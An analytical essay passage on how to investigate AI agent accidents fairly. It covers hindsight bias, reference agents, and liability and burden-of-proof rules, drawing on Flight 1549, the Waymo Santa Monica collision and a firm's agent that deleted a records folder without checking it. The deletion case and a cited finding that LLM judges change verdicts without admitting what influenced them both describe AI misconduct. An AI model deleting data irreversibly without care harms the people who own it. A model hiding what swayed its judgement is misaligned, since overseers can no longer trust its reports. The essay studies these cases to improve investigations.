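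Hindsight can also enter through the prompts investigators use for re-runs, because they know which fact mattered. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how language models gather medical evidence, shows how much being given such a fact can help a model. In 33 cases, researchers added one fact after the model's first step. The model got 48.5% of the cases right when they added the fact ranked most important in hindsight, and 3.0% when they added a less important one.

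The firm's hints avoided facts about the folder's contents, but the people who wrote them knew about the loss. They chose a reminder about recovering from mistakes because they knew this mistake was irreversible. Someone who hasn't read the case could write the general reminders instead.

### The Flight 1549 simulations

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of geese soon after taking off from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, wanted to know whether he could have glided to a runway instead.

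According to the NTSB's accident report, pilots flew 20 attempts in an engineering simulator that reproduced the aircraft's weight, position, speed and altitude and the wind that day. The investigators discarded five because of poor data or simulator faults. In the other 15, the pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the engines lost thrust. The investigators also made one run in which the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning:

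| Destination | When the pilot turned | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | Immediately | 2 of 6 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | Immediately | 5 of 7 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | Immediately | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | After 35 seconds | 0 of 1 |

Eight of the 15 immediate turns succeeded. But the pilots had received a full briefing on the manoeuvre, so they knew that the engines would fail and how they would respond. The NTSB notes that an immediate turn doesn't account for the time a crew needs to recognise what has happened and choose a course of action, so it added the 35 seconds.

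A single failed run is weak statistical evidence, but the flight data make the failure easier to believe. The real aircraft fell from about 3,060 feet to 1,650 feet in 40 seconds, so a pilot who turned later had much less height to reach the runway. The delay corrected only for lost time. The pilot in that run still knew the engines wouldn't restart, whereas the real crew spent part of the flight trying to restart them.

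Sullenberger also had to choose without knowing whether an attempt to return to LaGuardia would work. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have had nowhere else to land. MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reports that Airbus, which built the aircraft, called a return to runway 13 "technically feasible" in its filing but said the pilots had made the right decision. According to WNYC's *Did Sully Do the Right Thing?* (2010), the NTSB agreed that the river landing gave the best chance of a survivable accident. I suspect that if passengers had drowned, many people would have treated the same eight simulator landings as proof that he should have turned back.

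The firm's instructed re-runs resemble the immediate turns because somebody had already chosen the precaution for the agent. At step 9, the agent would first have had to notice a reason for doubt and decide what to do. Subtracting the steps this would have taken from those available in the re-runs would be equivalent to adding the 35-second delay.

Losing two or three steps would hardly matter with 31 left. But suppose the agent had only five steps left, and needed two to recognise that it should make a backup and four to make it. Re-runs in which the agent was told to make the backup would succeed, even though an agent that had to think of it itself would have run out of steps. To choose a fair deduction for recognition time, the investigators could look at harmless jobs in which the agent did make a check, and count the steps between the first sign of a problem and the start of the check.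 They should report results with and without the deduction, as the NTSB did.

### Language models as judges

A firm may also use a language model to read the transcripts, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Little research has examined whether hindsight affects a model's judgement. No published study appears to have asked language models to judge the same omitted precaution with different outcomes, as Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to do.

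*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the closest test. It used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models estimated how likely an outcome was before learning what had happened, then estimated again afterwards, when they were told to set the outcome aside. In four set-ups, which used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the second estimates were slightly lower than the first. Knowing the outcome would normally raise the estimates, so the models may have overcorrected.

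When Jhang removed the instruction to set the outcome aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.93 percentage points and those of Gemini Flash at high effort rose by 0.85. Both increases are below the five points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference of interest. The format of the question mattered about as much. Asking Gemini Flash at high effort for five weighted estimates instead of one raised its after-the-fact estimates by 4.53 points relative to foresight. The situations came from a public dataset the models may have seen in training, and none involved deciding whether somebody was at fault. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines.

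Many tools for investigating agents deliberately give the judge the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a set of failed runs for testing whether models can identify the agent and step responsible. *CoLFA* (2026), tested on the same runs, gives its judge the correct answer to the task but tells it to assess each action on the information available at that step. The instruction is sensible, but the judge must still select one decisive error, so it cannot conclude that every step was reasonable and the result was bad luck. The firm's investigators need to be able to reach that conclusion.

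Asking an AI judge whether the outcome influenced it is a poor check. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gave models irrelevant information about the source, date or author of the texts they were comparing, and the models often changed their verdicts without mentioning that information. Warning the judge may not help either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), judges gave scores closer to those somebody else had already given, and neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect where they were tested.

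### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is to use assessors who don't know the outcome. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, people who didn't know about the flood gave very different answers from those who did, and telling people to allow for hindsight didn't remove the difference. The firm could cut the transcript just before the agent wrote anything at step 9 and ask outsiders to write down which precautions the agent should take next, before they learn what was in the folder. Other people can judge whether a precaution would have saved the records, because that requires knowing the contents.

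An AI assessor may already know the outcome from its training data or find it online. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for the first problem by asking a model whether a company's share price went up or down on a given date, and measuring how much probability it gives to "up" and "down" instead of "unknown". For 7,806 questions about 2024, after the model's training data ended, the combined probability of "up" and "down" never reached 0.01%. The firm could similarly ask the assessor what export_cache contained, with "unknown" as one of the answers.

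A more thorough approach is to use a model trained only on text from before the accident. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) released a series of these, including one trained on no text written after 1999. However, such models are weaker than ordinary ones.

Search is harder to control. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated that about 1.65% of the search results its forecasting system received revealed information from after the system's intended cutoff date. If leaks were independent, an assessor that read 50 results would have a 56% chance of seeing at least one. There may be nothing online about a private accident like the firm's, but an assessor of the Hugging Face attack should have no search tool.

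An assessor who receives a single transcript from an accident investigator will guess that something went wrong at the end, even if the transcript omits the outcome. The firm can make this guess less useful by mixing the harmful run with harmless ones, including some in which the agent deleted real caches without looking inside them.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a language model used as an assessor should also be tested on correct runs. Mohammadi took correct runs of a simulated customer-service agent and made 300 faulty ones by changing one step in each, for example by skipping the check on whether a customer was eligible for a refund. A small model flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but also all 100 correct runs in the test. A larger model, told to check each step, flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the correct ones. If the test had included only faulty runs, the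 small model would have looked like the better judge.

These faults were artificial and the study didn't examine hindsight, but the same comparison can reveal outcome bias. The firm could give two groups of assessors the same transcript, then tell one group that the folder held records and the other that it held temporary files. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second fault the agent, the outcome raised the share who fault it by about 30 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 28 points, so the firm would need more people, or AI judges run hundreds of times.

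Drawing the precautions from guidance older than the accident also helps, because the accident can't have influenced it. Logic supports this more than experiments do, and investigators who know the cause can still choose the document that suits it. Old guidance may also fit the situation badly. The Flight 1549 crew had a checklist for the failure of both engines, but Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet. It called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, which the pilots judged they couldn't reach from their altitude, and they had no time to begin its second and third parts. An investigator who only counted the omitted steps would have blamed the crew for omitting steps they couldn't have carried out.

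Investigators who already know the outcome can at least argue the opposite case. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a case history and told some of them the diagnosis. Those who had to write down one reason for each possible diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't. Similarly, the firm's investigators could write the best argument that export_cache was an ordinary cache, using only what was in the agent's context, before deciding how strong the reasons for doubt were. This takes an hour and needs no outsiders, but it only reduces the bias, so I would also use blinded assessors where the firm can find any.

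### Can discounting hindsight excuse carelessness?

One objection is that these methods favour careless agents. An agent that deletes folders without looking inside them will seem more reasonable to people who don't know what it destroyed, and an accident sometimes draws attention to a warning that everybody should have noticed. Hindsight bias is also small on average, so investigators who discount every criticism made in hindsight could easily overcorrect.

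That is a good argument against a general discount, such as demanding stronger proof of fault in every case. But blinding the assessors to the outcome doesn't lower the standard of care. They can still see everything that gave the agent reason to check the folder. Withholding later information from them doesn't protect an agent that failed to look, just as the Rendulic rule doesn't protect commanders who avoid learning the facts. If blinded assessors still fault the deletion, the finding is stronger because it doesn't depend on knowing about the loss.

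Blinded assessors may still miss a real warning, particularly in a transcript of several thousand pages. Investigators who know the outcome are better at finding warnings because they know what to look for. If they find a passage that looks like a warning, they can show it to a new assessor who doesn't know what happened, along with a few unremarkable passages from the same run. They can then ask which, if any, gave the agent a reason to stop and check.

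## How can a case be decided when the agent's ability cannot be established?

Suppose the bookkeeping firm's insurer takes up the case a year after the deletion. The developer has withdrawn the snapshot, nobody ran the instructed tests in time, and no stored results link the old version to its successor. The transcript still shows that the agent could run a listing command, but nobody can measure how reliably it could copy 38 gigabytes. The insurer has to decide the claim anyway. It could specify another performer and ask what that performer could have done in the agent's place, or it could decide which side loses when the evidence is insufficient. It could also record that the question is open.

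### Negligence law's objective standard

Courts have long judged people without measuring what they were capable of. In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. The rick caught fire and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, and that he shouldn't have to pay for lacking the highest order of intelligence. Chief Justice Tindal rejected this argument because a standard based on each person's own judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The court instead asked whether the man had shown the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

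English courts apply this standard even to people who are still learning. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp post on her third lesson and injured her instructor. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver.

The standard does allow for some differences between people. Courts generally compare a child with other children of the same age. In the United States, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* also treats a physical disability, or skill well above average, as one of the circumstances to consider.

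A reference agent is a hypothetical agent of a specified standard. Investigators judge conduct by what it could have done instead of what the actual agent could have done. A finding that the reference agent could have copied export_cache therefore shows only what an agent of that standard could do, and the firm's agent may have been better or worse.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Vehicle regulators have gone furthest in defining a reference performer numerically. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver's help, and it requires that they not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance describes a competent and careful human driver as the standard for deciding which collisions are preventable.

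When another car cuts in, this driver perceives a risk once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down. The braking then builds to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h when the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals a stationary car. Counting from the moment the stationary car comes into view, the stopping distance is:

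d = v(t_e + t_r) + (v·t_b − a·t_b²/6) + (v − a·t_b/2)²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t_e the evaluation time, t_r the reaction time, t_b the time the braking takes to build up, and a the full deceleration. The three parts are the distance covered before braking, while the braking builds up, and under full braking. At 60 km/h they come to 19.2, 9.5 and 13.6 metres, a total of 42.3 metres. A careful reference driver would therefore stop in time if the stationary car were 45 metres away, so the collision would count as preventable, but would hit the car if it were 35 metres away.

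The result for 35 metres depends heavily on what the investigator assumes:

| Who is driving | Speed | Delay before braking | Stopping distance | Result at 35 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference driver | 60 km/h | 1.15 s | 42.3 m | Hits the car at about 38 km/h |
| Reference driver who had already slowed down | 50 km/h | 1.15 s | 32.7 m | Stops |
| Automated system with faster reactions | 60 km/h | 0.3 s | 28.2 m | Stops |

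An automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds could have avoided this collision, yet judging it by the reference driver's result would excuse it. A driver with ordinary human reactions could also have avoided the collision if they had a reason to slow down beforehand. The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) links "careful" to perceiving risk in time, but a calculation that begins when the obstacle appears leaves out anything a driver should have noticed earlier.

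### The Santa Monica collision

That omission became the main point of dispute after a driverless Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo also claimed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its peer-reviewed model. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so at 6 mph it is about 18% of the energy at 14 mph.

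Waymo's best-known reference driver is NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) explains that the company wanted a higher benchmark than the average driver, so it excluded the human errors that most often contribute to crashes. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the signs of a conflict build up. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), changing one number in the response-time formula has much the same effect as picking a different percentile of human drivers. The strictness of the test therefore depends on what looks like a technical setting.

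Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's system with NIEON in 16 simulated conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of the collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The researchers acknowledge that no human driver is always as attentive as NIEON. With only 16 cases, a difference of two is small, although they also report that Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury more than NIEON did in every case.

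Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, objects to the comparison itself. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he assumes that Waymo's claim rests on a model like NIEON, which measures how a driver reacts once the child is visible. He argues that a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down, because a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event during school drop-off. He adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

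In an earlier Waymo study, the company's simulated system prevented more than half of the potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for instance by slowing down early to let another vehicle turn. A comparison that starts when the emergency begins leaves out such precautions.

A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that a slightly lower speed might have prevented the collision. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square of the speed by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. If the child had appeared at the same distance and the brakes had worked equally hard, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. This uses rounded speeds and ignores where she would have been a moment later, so it doesn't prove that the collision was avoidable. But it does show that an attentive driver who hits the child at 14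 mph is only one possible comparison.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 28 January. According to the agency's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the investigation would examine whether the car had used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians present. It would also cover how the system behaves around school zones, whether the system keeps to speed limits there, and what Waymo did after the impact.

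The regulator then asked for evidence about the actual system: video from at least 30 seconds before the collision, the paths the car had planned and those it had predicted for other road users, an explanation of its decisions, and every related simulation. It also asked what Waymo had changed in the system over three years, and whether and when it had withdrawn the original version. The public text of Waymo's reply contains these requests but no answers.

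The NTSB is conducting a separate investigation. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (3 March 2026), confirms that the car was travelling at 17 mph and braked. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The nine-year-old child got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the one in front. She reported minor injuries. The account gives no probable cause and no impact speed, so the figures of 6 and 14 mph remain the company's claims.

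The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report of 9 November 2026, mentions the January investigation without giving an outcome. The new inquiry concerns a software fix meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights.

### A reference agent for the deleted folder

The insurer could build a reference agent for the firm's case. The insurer would need a model with public weights, so that both sides could run the same snapshot for years. The model must also have been released before the accident, so that the accident couldn't have influenced it. The insurer would run this model from step 9 in the firm's original set-up.

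The insurer would also have to decide whether to test what the reference agent would do or what it could do. Negligence law compares the defendant's conduct with what a prudent person would have done. For an agent, that means running the reference agent without telling it to take the precaution. But the firm's rule concerns feasible precautions, so the insurer needs runs in which the reference agent is told to take the precaution.

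This approach works even when the original model is no longer available, produces the same result for every insurer that uses the same reference, and allows one set of runs to serve many similar claims. It also removes the perverse incentive that the feasibility rule gives companies to avoid findings against their agents by deploying less capable ones.

However, the verdicts will be wrong about some agents. Suppose the reference agent copies a 38-gigabyte folder successfully 60% of the time, and the firm's threshold is 80%. An agent that would have succeeded 99% of the time then escapes blame for not trying. If the reference agent instead succeeds 90% of the time, an agent that would have succeeded only 20% of the time is found at fault for not attempting a copy that would probably have failed.

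Holding a weak agent to a standard it can't meet may trouble people less than holding a person to one, as in *Vaughan v Menlove*, because no one suffers for having been born with poor judgement. The consequences fall on whoever chose the agent, who could have chosen a better one. But a finding against a weak agent can lead its owner to choose the wrong remedy. A reminder in the prompt may help if the agent could have taken the precaution, but if it couldn't, the owner needs a different model or scaffold.

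A larger difficulty is the lack of an agreed reference for general software agents. Regulation 157 covers a narrow task in which reaction time and braking account for much of the outcome, and there are many human drivers to measure. Even for driving, Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* distinguishes an always-attentive driver from Koopman's stricter standard of a driver who also adjusts to the context. For an agent that tidies file servers, the reference could be a competent human administrator, the average commercial agent at the time or the best one, and each could give a different verdict on the same deletion. An insurer should name the reference in the policy, because choosing it after the accident would let the insurer choose the verdict.

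### Proposals for a "reasonable AI"

Legal scholars have proposed similar standards for AI in general. Ryan Abbott argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that when a computer does a job more safely than a reasonable person would, courts should judge its harmful acts under negligence instead of strict liability, which requires no fault. Courts would look at what the computer did, not how its maker designed it. The supplier would still pay damages, since a computer can't. Abbott also argued that once computers are safer than people at a task, courts should judge people by what a reasonable computer would have done.

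Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a related argument in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They doubt that AI systems have intentions, so they argue that the law should hold the systems to objective standards of conduct and make the people and companies behind them responsible. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights or full legal personality. Mihailis Diamantis proposed a negligence standard for AI in *Reasonable AI* (2025). In criticizing Waymo in 2026, Koopman applied the same kind of standard to a single accident, with a careful human as the reference.

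None of this work solves the insurer's problem of choosing a reference. A court that adopted Abbott's standard would still have to decide which computer is the reasonable one. The proposals also concern who should pay after an accident. An objective standard may work well for that purpose even when it is wrong about a particular agent, but an investigator learns little from it about what that agent could have done.

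### Letting the burden of proof decide

The insurer could instead leave the agent's ability unresolved and apply a rule about who has to prove it. In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. If the customer has to prove that a backup was feasible and the evidence is missing, the customer loses on that point.

Some laws reverse this. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40, an employer accused of breaking such a duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This puts the burden on the side that usually knows most about the workplace. A similar argument supports putting it on the company that runs an agent, since that company controls the logs and can test the agent before the model disappears. But a small firm may control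 very little. The bookkeeping firm couldn't make the developer keep the snapshot available, although it could save its transcript and run tests early.

Courts can also draw an adverse inference, which means presuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost or withheld it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them at trial, so the judge told the jury to value them as the finest stones that would fit the setting.

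US federal courts are now more cautious about presuming that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved records for a lawsuit but lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps, and they cannot be restored or replaced. The court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side, but it may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them.

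The requirement of intent also makes sense as a matter of evidence. Suppose the insurer is undecided about what some lost test results showed. If the firm had seen them, and was 60% likely to delete damaging results but only 10% likely to delete harmless ones, the deletion raises the probability that they were damaging from 50% to:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 86%

If the results disappeared because the software deletes everything after 30 days, the loss was equally likely whatever they showed, so the probability stays at 50%. A duty to keep logs, like the one in the EU's AI Act, may make a loss easier to criticise, but it doesn't change what the missing log is likely to have contained.

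An adverse inference also depends on who lost the evidence. If the firm denies that its agent broke the rule and has destroyed the test results, a court might presume that the agent could have made the backup. If the customer sues the developer for selling an unreliable product and the developer has destroyed the same results, the court might presume that the agent couldn't have made it. Both presumptions may be fair to the parties, even though they contradict each other about what the agent could do. A report that relies on one should therefore make clear that the presumption settles the dispute between the parties but leaves the agent's ability unresolved.

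### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has written disclosure duties and presumptions into Directive 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product.

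The directive would probably not help the bookkeeping firm's customer, because only natural persons can claim under it and it covers the loss of data only if nobody uses the data for professional purposes. Suppose instead that an agent on somebody's home computer deletes eleven years of family photographs. The directive covers that loss, and the owner claims for it.

Under Article 9, the owner must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could matter a great deal with a transcript of several thousand pages. The developer can also ask for relevant evidence from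 the owner.

Article 10 begins with the normal burden. The owner has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. The court must presume a defect, however, in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered
- the owner shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage
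- the owner shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused it.

Another presumption applies if technical or scientific complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove after the developer has disclosed its evidence. The owner then needs to show only that the agent was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with tests showing that the agent reliably keeps backups.

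Under these rules, courts judge a product and the companies responsible for it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An agent that could not have made a backup may therefore be defective because of that inability, even though the same inability would excuse it under a rule about feasible precautions. It may be a mistake to read a court's finding of a defect as a finding that the agent could have done better, because the defect may be that it could not. The directive shares one caution with US Rule 407: a product is not defective merely because its maker later released a better one.

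The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which came closer to judging conduct. If a defendant failed to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system, a court would have presumed that the defendant had broken its duty of care. That presumption would still have concerned the defendant's conduct, not the agent's. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

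### Recording that the question is open

An investigator, unlike a court, doesn't have to decide in favor of one side, and can report each precaution as shown feasible, shown infeasible, or not determinable. Similarly, doctors in the United States can record on a death certificate that they could not determine whether the death was an accident, a suicide or a homicide.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a system for classifying AI incidents that labels each technical cause "known" or "potential", depending on how firmly the evidence supports it. They also suggest marking each date in a report as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would suit the facts behind a finding on feasibility. If the firm has only a disk reading from step 4, the space available at step 9 is an estimate, and the report should label it as one.

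Investigators can find a precaution feasible only if they have evidence that the option was open, the information was available and the agent had the ability. Disproving any one of these conditions is enough to find it infeasible, and otherwise the finding is "not determinable". The firm's threshold for ability is an 80% success rate, so 47 complete backups in 50 instructed re-runs show ability. Four in 50 show a lack of ability, because the 95% interval of about 3% to 19% is entirely below the threshold. The interval for 38 in 50 is about 63% to 86%, which includes the threshold, so the investigators should report that more runs could settle the matter.

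For the insurer, who has the transcript but no re-runs, the findings would be:

| Precaution at step 9 | Finding | Basis, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List the contents | Shown feasible | The agent ran a similar command at step 6, had reason to look and had 31 steps left |
| Copy the folder | Not determinable | Instructed re-runs of the withdrawn snapshot, which only the developer could now provide |
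| Ask the employee | Shown feasible | The agent had a question tool and could write clear messages |

The firm's rule required every feasible precaution, so the agent breached it by omitting the listing, even though it is still unknown whether the backup was feasible. The insurer would still not know whether the listing would have saved the records.

Investigators who don't want to offend anyone can use a finding of "not determinable" to avoid a decision. Naming the missing evidence makes this harder, because readers can ask whether anyone tried to get it. The report should also say who held the evidence and when it was lost. Otherwise a company could benefit from letting its logs expire, knowing that the worst result would be "not determinable".

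The insurer still has to pay the claim or refuse it, even when no one can determine whether the agent could have taken a precaution. It can decide without guessing at the agent's ability if the policy already specifies who bears the loss in such cases. The policy could assign the loss to the firm only when the firm could have kept the missing evidence, such as the transcript or the results of tests run before the snapshot's retirement date.
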